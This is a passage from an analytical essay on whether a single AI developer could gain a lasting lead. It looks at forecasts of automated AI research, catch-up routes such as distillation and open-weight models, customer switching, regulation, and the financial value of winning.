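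A workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2025 also ended without agreement. In Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the organisers describe four ways that automation could develop:

- Each improvement speeds up the next, and AI becomes far more capable than humans.
- AI does more and more of the research, but progress levels off because discoveries become too hard to make.
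- AI automates coding and experiments, while tasks it can't do hold back everything else.
- AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps creating new ones that need humans.

The gap would keep widening by itself only if improvements compound. If discoveries become too hard to make, the leader slows down and followers can catch up. If humans remain essential, a follower can hire them. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle which of these is happening, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. For example, when AI struggles with a task, sceptics may see a fundamental limit while others see a software problem that someone will soon fix.

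Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. In *Automating AI Research*, he estimated in May 2026 that there was at least a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. One of his examples is a test in which a model must speed up a small training program. Anthropic's best model made the program run 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

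Clark acknowledged that computers can easily check the results of some of this work and that AI hadn't yet produced radical new ideas. In another of his examples, AI agents trained small models to a score of 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human experts. There is now less reason for his doubt about new ideas. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported in November that an OpenAI model had begun to answer long-standing questions in mathematics one after another.

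Even if Clark is right, his 60% is not the probability that one developer will dominate. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Toner and colleagues note, and several start-ups are working on the same thing. If two developers succeeded three months apart, there would be a large gap and a short lag, as in the worked example.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected estimates of how much AI was already helping researchers. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the estimate from METR's own research was about twice as productive. Both reports included cautions about these numbers. Anthropic also said that its staff were adding eight times as much code to its software, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Thomas Kwa argues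 in one of METR's *Notes* that the eightfold increase still implies that individual researchers were more than twice as productive.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought such gains were probably too small to speed up AI progress much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI introduced those models first, but its main rivals soon had their own, so the faster progress didn't give OpenAI a lasting lead.

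The most striking evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. In a footnote reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI said that this improvement had accelerated steeply in 2026.

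In the same footnote, OpenAI attributed the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, so automated research is only part of the explanation. The change also looks more dramatic because pretraining loss had improved so slowly before it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Pretraining loss doesn't measure those stages, so overall progress can't have sped up as much as the improvement in loss did.

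OpenAI expects further improvement, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But despite the improvement so far, Artificial Analysis still ranked OpenAI's best public model behind Anthropic's in November. Without comparable figures from Anthropic and Google, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is catching up or all three developers have accelerated together.

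## How rivals, customers and governments shrink a lead

Followers catch up partly because repeating a result costs less than reaching it first. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from early 2025, Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a follower that matches a model *t* months later pays

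(1/4)^(*t*/12)

of the original cost. That is 71% after three months, 50% after six and 25% after a year. The discount is largest for developers that are far behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually match one another within about three months, when they would save less than a third, so falling costs alone don't explain why they stay so close.

Grogan bases the claim that models are becoming a commodity partly on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. R1's reported training cost was under $6 million, while Amodei had projected $5 billion to $10 billion for frontier training runs in 2025 and 2026. But DeepSeek was matching a model that OpenAI had already released, whereas Amodei's projection was for models that nobody had built yet. R1 is therefore good evidence that repeating a result is cheap, but not of how much it costs to achieve it first.

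Training material also gets cheaper. Frontier developers pay a premium for new data sets and for simulated environments where models practise tasks. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell the same material to other buyers for far less a few months later.

### Papers, gossip and job offers

Once one developer shows that an idea works, its rivals can put far more effort into it with less risk of wasting their time. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after Roger Bannister did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1.

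Some developers publish their methods in detail. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which saves a lot of computing power. Grogan points out that DeepSeek described this and its other main efficiencies in public reports, so any American developer can use them too.

Researchers also take what they know to their next employer. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package of over $200 million. His pay isn't a measure of how many months of progress Meta gained by hiring him, and nobody seems to have measured such gains for any of the leading developers.

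Anthropic has become more careful about what it reveals. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If developers keep their methods for automating research this secret, rivals may take longer to copy them than they took to copy reasoning models, though they already know a speed-up is possible.

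### Training on the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the responses. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling their models to build a competing product.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so anyway, through more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April. In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges, made between May and July, to Alibaba. That month, the FBI and other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically copying American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*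 (2026).

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copying helped. The best estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should by itself put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months.

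Subtracting one from the other gives a lag of 6.5 months, which is close to what outsiders observe. The match is a little too close, because it leaves almost nothing for staff moves, published research or stolen secrets to explain. ChinaTalk's article suggests that all forms of copying together are worth more than 6.5 months, and that the true lag is about two months longer than release dates imply.

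Distillation may already be getting harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The defences work less well for coding agents, because most of an agent's tools run on the customer's own computer. A distiller can therefore record each edit and test, and check automatically whether the code works.

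Even if distillation stopped and Chinese developers fell 13 months behind, the leader would still have to pull ahead of its American rivals. Nobody has published an estimate of how much those rivals gain from distilling one another's models.

### Building on open weights

A developer that starts by downloading an open-weight model gets most of the leader's old abilities. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A derivative can be a small adaptation for a single task, so the count measures how many people build on open models, not how many could challenge Anthropic.

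The strongest open-weight model in summer 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot called it comparable to the best American models, but a joint assessment by the US and UK governments put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The White House said Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American developers. If so, everyone who downloads K3 gets part of what Moonshot learned from those developers.

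As long as someone keeps releasing open models that are about six months behind the leader's, any company with enough chips to run them can stay roughly that close. This limit on the lead would disappear if developers stopped publishing their models' weights. Meta made its Llama models widely available through 2025 but kept the weights of Muse Spark private in 2026.

### Customers who use more and pay the same

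In autumn 2026, American businesses used much more AI but spent little more on it. Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, and that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Econ Lab reported that total spending rose by only 1.65% in October, while the average price of a million tokens (the fragments of text developers charge for) fell by 21% in a month.

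Together, the October figures imply that usage rose by about 29% (1.0165/0.79). The price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage rise in usage for each 1% fall in price, was about 1.07, so the extra usage only just made up for the lower price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) had already estimated short-run elasticities of just above one from earlier data. The agreement may be partly luck, because businesses were also finding new uses for AI in October, and the average price falls whenever customers move to cheaper models, even if no developer cuts its prices.

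A large customer that had committed to a fixed amount couldn't have cut its spending by 10% in a month. The August drop therefore suggests that contracts do little to stop the biggest customers from leaving quickly, although Ramp's figures measure payments, not contract terms.

Having the best model also brought Anthropic fewer new customers than expected. Claude Fable 5 topped the Epoch index after its release in June, but businesses adopted it slowly, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Mint reported that some customers disliked its safety restrictions and that many companies had realised they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks.

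On the other side, Ramp's *Three things 'experts' got wrong about AI* reports that average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold, despite predictions that models would converge and spending would level off. Even as growth slowed, the share of spending that went to the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI rose from 67.7% in September to 69.5% in October.

### A third of the usage and 4% of the money

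In September 2026, Enterprise Technology Research surveyed 200 companies and found that open-weight models handled more than a third of their AI usage, up from 23% a year earlier. The companies expected that share to reach 41% within 12 months, according to Bloomberg Opinion (2026). Menlo Ventures puts open models at 19% of usage and 4% of spending.

These figures conflict less than they appear to. If open models supply a share *u* of usage and cost *p* times as much as closed ones, their share of spending is

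*up* / (*up* + 1 − *u*)

Menlo's two figures imply that *p* is about 0.18, so open models cost less than a fifth as much as closed ones. At that price, a third of usage would be about 8% of spending, and 41% of usage would be about 11%. Even if the higher survey is right, open-weight developers are far from taking half of all model revenue. They reduce a leader's power over customers mainly by offering a cheap alternative, which limits what the leader can charge for routine work.

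Customers switch models most where switching is easiest. On OpenRouter, where a programmer can change models by editing a line of code, closed models had about 80% of usage in mid-2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers had 23%, although their total usage was still rising. The later figure leaves out other companies' closed models, so the actual fall in closed models' share was somewhat smaller. OpenRouter also attracts people who want to switch, and *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it handles just under 1% of the market.

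The biggest customers can also build their own models. Bloomberg Opinion reported that Microsoft and Meta have cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own systems to save money. Since 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, a few such decisions could remove more revenue than thousands of small subscriptions bring in.

### Why many customers stay anyway

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once and that a new model gained most of its users within weeks. Demirer and colleagues added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that, over time, more firms used several models, but most still concentrated their use on one. They interpret this as experimentation. A firm that has tested a second model can switch to it more quickly, so even a supplier with nearly all of a customer's business may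 have to keep its prices down.

Switching costs money, because a company has to rewrite instructions, test the new model and learn where it fails. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for a model, a rival's equally good model would save it $200,000 a year, and switching would cost $300,000. The switch would pay for itself after 18 months. But if the current supplier is likely to match the offer within three months, switching would save only $50,000 before then, and the company should stay. Short leads therefore discourage switching, which may be one reason that developers' revenue hasn't followed their models' test scores.

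Developers can encourage customers to gain this kind of experience. In Xu and colleagues' model, a customer gets better at adapting one developer's AI models the more it uses them. When this effect is weak, the developer charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When it is strong enough, the developer charges a low fee at first, so that the customer learns more about its models and later finds a rival's more expensive to adopt. This strategy is harder to sustain if most of what the customer learned also works with other developers' models.

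More than 80% of consumers use just one chatbot, which makes them look more loyal than businesses, but they can still switch. ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 41.8% in January 2026 to 30.7% in September, according to Big Technology. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next month, so many seem to have cut back without leaving. A leader in a growing market can also lose share without losing users, if most newcomers choose a rival.

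### Antitrust law and the Pentagon

US antitrust law allows a company to dominate a market by selling a better product, but it forbids mergers that would substantially reduce competition and forbids dominant companies to exclude rivals unfairly. The authorities can challenge a merger before it happens, so the law is a real obstacle to a developer that wants to buy its main rivals. Exclusion cases are much slower. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. At the same speed, a case that began in January 2027 would reach that stage in December 2031, after both forecast deadlines.

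Antitrust law can also stop developers from slowing down together. Felstead explains that an agreement between competitors to pause development might count as an illegal restriction of output, and that the risk of investigation could deter even agreements that benefit the public. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows. Without an exemption, a leader that wants to slow down for safety may have to do so alone and give up part of its lead.

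Governments can act much faster as customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which kept it from depending on any one of them. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company lost access to government contracts. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

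Anthropic sued in March, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

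The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every developer that runs a closed model has that ability, so the reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google too. The same reasoning also supports Grogan's claim that governments will prefer open-weight models, which a supplier cannot withdraw or change once the government holds a copy.

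The designation hasn't ended Anthropic's commercial lead. The share of US businesses paying for its models rose from 43.5% in July to 44.8% in October. Other government orders could do more damage. In June the Commerce Department banned Anthropic from deploying its Mythos and Fable models anywhere in the world, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). Anthropic was releasing new Fable models again by September, but its rivals were only about three months behind, so a ban of that length could have put one of them in first place.

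### Waiting before the next model

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law to keep AI from improving itself too quickly. A frontier developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

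These measures would slow AI progress less than their lengths suggest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland also estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks this figure is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and explain that researchers would keep working during each wait with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

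A delay that barely slows progress can still greatly reduce a lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the delay postpones Anthropic's next release by the full six weeks, it will halve a three-month lead, even if the most dangerous capabilities arrive only days later.

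A wait that applies equally to everyone leaves the lag unchanged. Suppose the leader finishes a model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. With a 60-day wait for both, the leader can use its model for research from 2 March and the rival from 31 May, so they are still three months apart. But if the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, the rival doesn't have to wait, because its model matches one that already exists. It can start on 1 April, a month after the leader. A 90-day wait would erase the lag.

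Anthropic's voluntary rule covers models that advance the frontier. So whether Amodei's proposed law would narrow the lead depends on whether it compares a new model with the world's best model or with the same developer's previous model.

The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested a rule to narrow the lead. It would let everyone except the developer of the top-ranked model use that model for frontier research. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down, but argued that developers who do want a slowdown should start with themselves. Howard said Anthropic was doing the reverse by using its best model for its own research, and that this would increase the imbalance of power.

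A limit that halved a leader's computing power while its rivals kept theirs would shorten its lead by only about three months. The Institute for Progress treats a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, as worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth a little over three. Losing three months would erase a typical lead over another American developer, but only about half of the American lead over China.

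Delaying a release can shrink a developer's lead or protect it. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Rivals can win customers during such a delay, but they can't distil a model they have no access to. ChinaTalk argues that longer delays would therefore preserve the true American lead over China and might widen it. The leader would still appear to be slipping on the Epoch index.

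Other developers also hold back at times. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. But OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections, so its restraint depends partly on what others do. Outsiders also have trouble confirming these delays. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic's own documents show when the company had planned to start training.

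### Whom the rules protect

Critics suspect that leading AI developers want regulation because it would protect them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends rules to its own benefit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe their warnings. Even if they do, they could still write rules that favour their own company.

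The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam made a more specific objection to Amodei's November plan, arguing that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. Fixed compliance costs do favor large incumbents. A cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 5% for one that earns $1 billion.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would require full licences only from developers with very large revenue and AI spending. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the Institute for Progress recommends avoiding rules that put cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies. An exemption can't remove the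 problem entirely, because a challenger that grows past the threshold will face the full cost of compliance just when it starts to threaten the leaders.

Rules that keep newcomers out would not protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google, which can afford the same lawyers. Such rules make a lasting group of two or three developers more likely, but they don't determine which of them wins. A government official could affect that by treating the leading developers differently. The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power to shut down AI systems and put a single official in the Commerce Department in charge of enforcement. If that official shut down the leading developer's models for several months and left its rivals alone, a rival would probably take the lead.

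## What winning would be worth in money

Finishing first in AI could be worth more than $250 billion a year to a developer in 2030, or nothing. The value depends more on the gap between the leader's earnings and the second-place company's than on the size of the AI market.

To estimate what a position in the market is worth, multiply the size of the market by the developer's share and its profit margin in each year, discount each year's profit, and add up the results:

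*V* = Σ *M*ₜ × *s*ₜ × *m*ₜ / (1 + *r*)^*t*

*M* is all developers' combined model revenue in year *t*, *s* is one developer's share of it, and *m* is the fraction of that developer's revenue left after it pays for chips, training and staff. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly return investors could expect from an equally risky investment. At a rate of 10%, a profit of $100 four years from now is worth $68 today. The sum covers the years in which the developer holds its position.

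The gain from winning is

*G* = *V*(first) − *V*(second) − *C*

where *C* is what a developer must spend beforehand to finish first, beyond what it would have spent to finish second. Most talk of a huge prize leaves out both subtractions. If first place earned $100 billion a year and second place earned $90 billion, the winner would be extremely rich, but winning would have been worth only $10 billion a year.

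### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn now

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

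The 19-fold difference between OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's compares two different measures. OpenAI's loss comes from an adjusted margin, and adjusted results usually leave out pay in shares. Anthropic's adjusted margin for the quarter was about 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. That is a profit of about $2.5 billion, so on adjusted figures OpenAI did about $13 billion worse in the quarter, although each company decides what to adjust. The $7 billion gap in revenue is also uncertain, because the companies count sales through cloud partners differently.

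Anthropic had an interest in looking financially healthy before it sold shares, but the law punishes false statements in a stock market filing. OpenAI gave its figures privately to investors while it was raising money, so outsiders have less reason to trust those figures.

Anthropic passed OpenAI without outspending it. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. The extra cost of winning can even be negative if a developer gets ahead through better choices rather than higher spending.

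Anthropic and OpenAI are about to spend much more. Bloomberg Opinion puts their combined spending on data centres, chips and computing power at $1.3 trillion through 2030. That equals the sum of two published figures: about $447.5 billion that Anthropic has committed to in contracts, and $856 billion that OpenAI forecasts. The true total is probably higher, because Anthropic's figure covers only the contracts it has already signed, while OpenAI's is its whole expected budget. OpenAI expects computing to cost slightly more than the $840 billion of revenue it hopes to collect over the same five years.

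### Projections for 2030 and who made them

Mint reports that Goldman Sachs, a lead bank on Anthropic's stock market offering, projects Anthropic's revenue will reach $636 billion in 2030. Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, reports a higher Goldman forecast. Goldman earns more from an offering when investors are eager to buy, and it discussed the forecast with a potential investor as the sale began.

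William Blair, an investment bank with no role in the offering, forecasts $414 billion. New Street Research, which sells its analysis to investors, expects $505 billion, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating*. OpenAI told its investors it was aiming for $446 billion.

| Who made the projection | Company | Revenue in 2030 | Interest in the number |
|---|---|---|---|
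| Goldman Sachs (Mint; Stanciuc) | Anthropic | $636 billion or $685 billion | Lead bank on the offering |
| New Street Research (CNA) | Anthropic | $505 billion | Sells research to investors |
| William Blair (Mint) | Anthropic | $414 billion | None in this offering, but may want later business |
| OpenAI (Mint) | OpenAI | $446 billion | Raising money |

The forecaster with the most to gain has the highest forecast, but forecasters with a stake in the outcome have also been far too low. In November 2025, Anthropic was aiming for revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Goldman now expects about $53 billion. OpenAI's projection for its 2030 revenue rose from $200 billion in November 2025 to $350 billion in September 2026 and $446 billion two months later. Because that projection more than doubled in a year, it is a poor basis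 for judging whether a company is worth 10% more or less than its share price.

The projections also conflict with the expectation of a single winner. When Goldman led SpaceX's June offering, it forecast that SpaceX's AI division would have revenue of $322 billion in 2030, as reported in El Balad's *جولدمان ساكس يتوقع قفزة هائلة في إيرادات أنثروبيك إلى 600 مليار دولار*. With Goldman's lower figure for Anthropic and OpenAI's own projection, the three companies would have combined revenue of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's share would be 45%, below the threshold of one half even before counting Google.

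Perhaps the forecasts can't all be right. $1.4 trillion is nearly as much as the research firm Gartner expects the whole world to spend on software in 2026. Each forecaster may have assumed its company would take customers from the others, so adding the forecasts could count the same customers twice.

Estimates of the total market are even less useful. Anthropic told investors that it could address a $30 trillion market, a figure that analysts consider as much marketing as calculation, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate*. By comparison, 191 large and medium-sized American technology companies had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Forget SpaceX's TAM*. Anthropic's figure makes sense only if it measures the wages paid for work that AI might do. Total pay in the United States was $15.7 trillion in 2025, and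 employers would have little reason to switch to AI if it cost as much as their staff.

Citigroup forecasts that the whole AI market will be worth more than $4.2 trillion by 2030, according to CNA's *Citigroup lifts AI market view to over $4 trillion on enterprise adoption*. That figure can't be multiplied by a developer's share of model revenue, because the two numbers describe different markets.

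### One winner, two equals or commodity prices

Suppose developers' combined model revenue is $1 trillion in 2030. That is William Blair's forecast for Anthropic, plus OpenAI's forecast for itself, plus $140 billion for all other developers.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who valued Anthropic before its public offering, expects operating margins of about 40% on the best models and 10% on cheap ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Based on his estimates, a winner might earn the full 40%, and two equal developers might each earn something in between. If models become a commodity, sellers might earn 10%. The market shares in these scenarios are assumptions.

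| Outcome in 2030 | First place earns | Second place earns | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winner | 70% share × 40% margin = $280 billion | 15% × 10% = $15 billion | $265 billion |
| Two equals | 40% × 25% = $100 billion | 40% × 25% = $100 billion | $0 |
| Commodity prices | 30% × 10% = $30 billion | 25% × 10% = $25 billion | $5 billion |

If two AI developers were equally successful, both would be among the most profitable companies in the world, but neither would gain anything from being called the winner. Doubling the market would double their profits, and the gain from winning would still be zero. So an investor who is sure that AI will be enormous still doesn't know whether winning matters.

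The value of winning also depends on how long the gain lasts. If the single winner holds its position from 2030 to 2034, the gain is worth about $755 billion at the end of 2026, at a 10% discount rate. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Value of the gain at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the lead | 1 to 10 | $180 billion to $1.2 trillion |
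| Winner's margin | 10% to 40% | $160 billion to $755 billion |
| Size of the market | $500 billion to $2 trillion | $380 billion to $1.5 trillion |
| Winner's share (second place gets half the rest) | 50% to 90% | $500 billion to $1 trillion |
| Discount rate | 15% to 8% | $580 billion to $840 billion |

If a single developer wins, the value of winning depends most on how long its lead lasts. If the winner had a 14% chance of losing its lead each year, as in personal computer software, and the gain ended with the lead, the gain would be worth about $830 billion on average. If the lead changed hands every few months, as it has on the Epoch index, the gain would be worth less than $180 billion. The ranges used for the inputs are only rough judgements, and with a narrower range for the length of the lead, another input would matter most.

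Profit margin matters almost as much as revenue but gets much less attention. Goldman forecasts that Anthropic will make an operating profit of $65.2 billion in 2030 on sales of $636 billion, a margin of about 10%. Damodaran uses a long-run margin of 27.5% for Anthropic, after allowing for cheaper products and regulation. At that margin, William Blair's lower sales forecast of $414 billion would produce $114 billion in profit, nearly twice Goldman's figure.

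None of these values includes the extra cost of trying to win. Suppose a developer has to outspend its rival by $50 billion a year from 2027 to 2029. That costs $124 billion in today's money, whether or not the developer wins. For a prize of $755 billion, the spending pays off only if it raises the developer's chance of becoming the single winner by at least 16.5 percentage points. If the rival matches this spending, neither company's chance improves and each is $124 billion poorer.

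### Slow customers and fixed bills

All of this assumes that customers will be ready to spend $1 trillion in 2030. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to doubt this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A bank can buy a better model in a day, but it will take much longer to decide which approvals still need a person and who is to blame when the model gets one wrong.

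Gartner's surveys fit that view. Only 13% of chief information officers thought their organisations had got significant or transformational value from AI, Big Technology reported, and only a quarter of procurement leaders had redesigned any roles because of it. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that AI companies had "all been too ambitious on timelines" and that society would adapt more slowly. His statement deserves some weight because it went against OpenAI's interest while the company was raising money. But Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year even though most companies had not reorganised. Much of that growth came from programmers, who may have needed to change their work less than other people will.

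A delay in the market's growth reduces the value of winning by more than the interest lost by waiting, because a lead can end before the market has grown. If the market didn't reach $1 trillion until 2032 and winning brought in little before then, a lead from 2030 to 2034 would be worth about $410 billion instead of $755 billion.

Goldman expects Anthropic's revenue to be $442 billion in 2029, according to El Balad. If growth ran one year late, revenue would reach that level in 2030, about 30% below Goldman's forecast for that year. Anthropic would still have to pay on schedule for the computing power it had ordered. Damodaran treats those commitments as nearly $500 billion of debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*.

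### Who else takes the money

Suppliers get paid before any developer makes a profit. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $10 billion in the third quarter, or 59% of its revenue. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Forecasters don't expect computing's share of Anthropic's revenue to fall much. Goldman forecasts that Anthropic will spend nearly $400 billion on computing in 2030, or 58% of the higher revenue figure, and New Street's forecast works out at 62%.

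Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell computing power to whichever developer is ahead. Bloomberg Opinion concludes that they hold the real power in the industry, although they have invested billions in AI developers and would suffer if those developers failed. Amazon's shares rose 4% and those of Google's parent, Alphabet, rose 2.1% on the day Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in computing commitments, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

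Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI's owner, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, according to Rolfes (2026, *Anthropic*). That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times the revenue of SpaceX's AI division in 2025. Google competes with Anthropic, but also sells it computing power and owns part of the company. Google already makes money when Anthropic does well, so it would gain less than OpenAI would from beating Anthropic.

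Cloud companies in turn pass much of what they receive to chip makers. Analysts expect Nvidia, the largest, to have revenue of $700 billion in 2027, about five times what Goldman expects for Anthropic that year. Scarcity helps suppliers keep their prices high. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice, at significantly higher prices than under long contracts. A single dominant developer might negotiate lower prices than several developers competing for the same chips. OpenAI and Google are also trying to reduce their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips.

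Application firms build products on top of the models and keep the difference between what customers pay them and what they pay the developer. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, told Mint that the right products and sales efforts could matter more than the best models. Box works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Levie would benefit if that were true. Developers now sell their own coding agents and have set up consulting firms, which suggests they at least partly agree. According to a person familiar with Ode, Anthropic's consulting venture, more than half of the clients it had helped redesign their processes raised their profits by at least $10 million.

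Those profits belong to users, who may get the largest share of the value. Big Technology gives the example of engineers at the internet company Cloudflare, who spent $1,100 on OpenAI's Codex to rebuild a product in three days. If the same work would otherwise have taken $50,000 of engineers' time, OpenAI received about 2% of the value, before its own costs.

### The 2% that innovators keep

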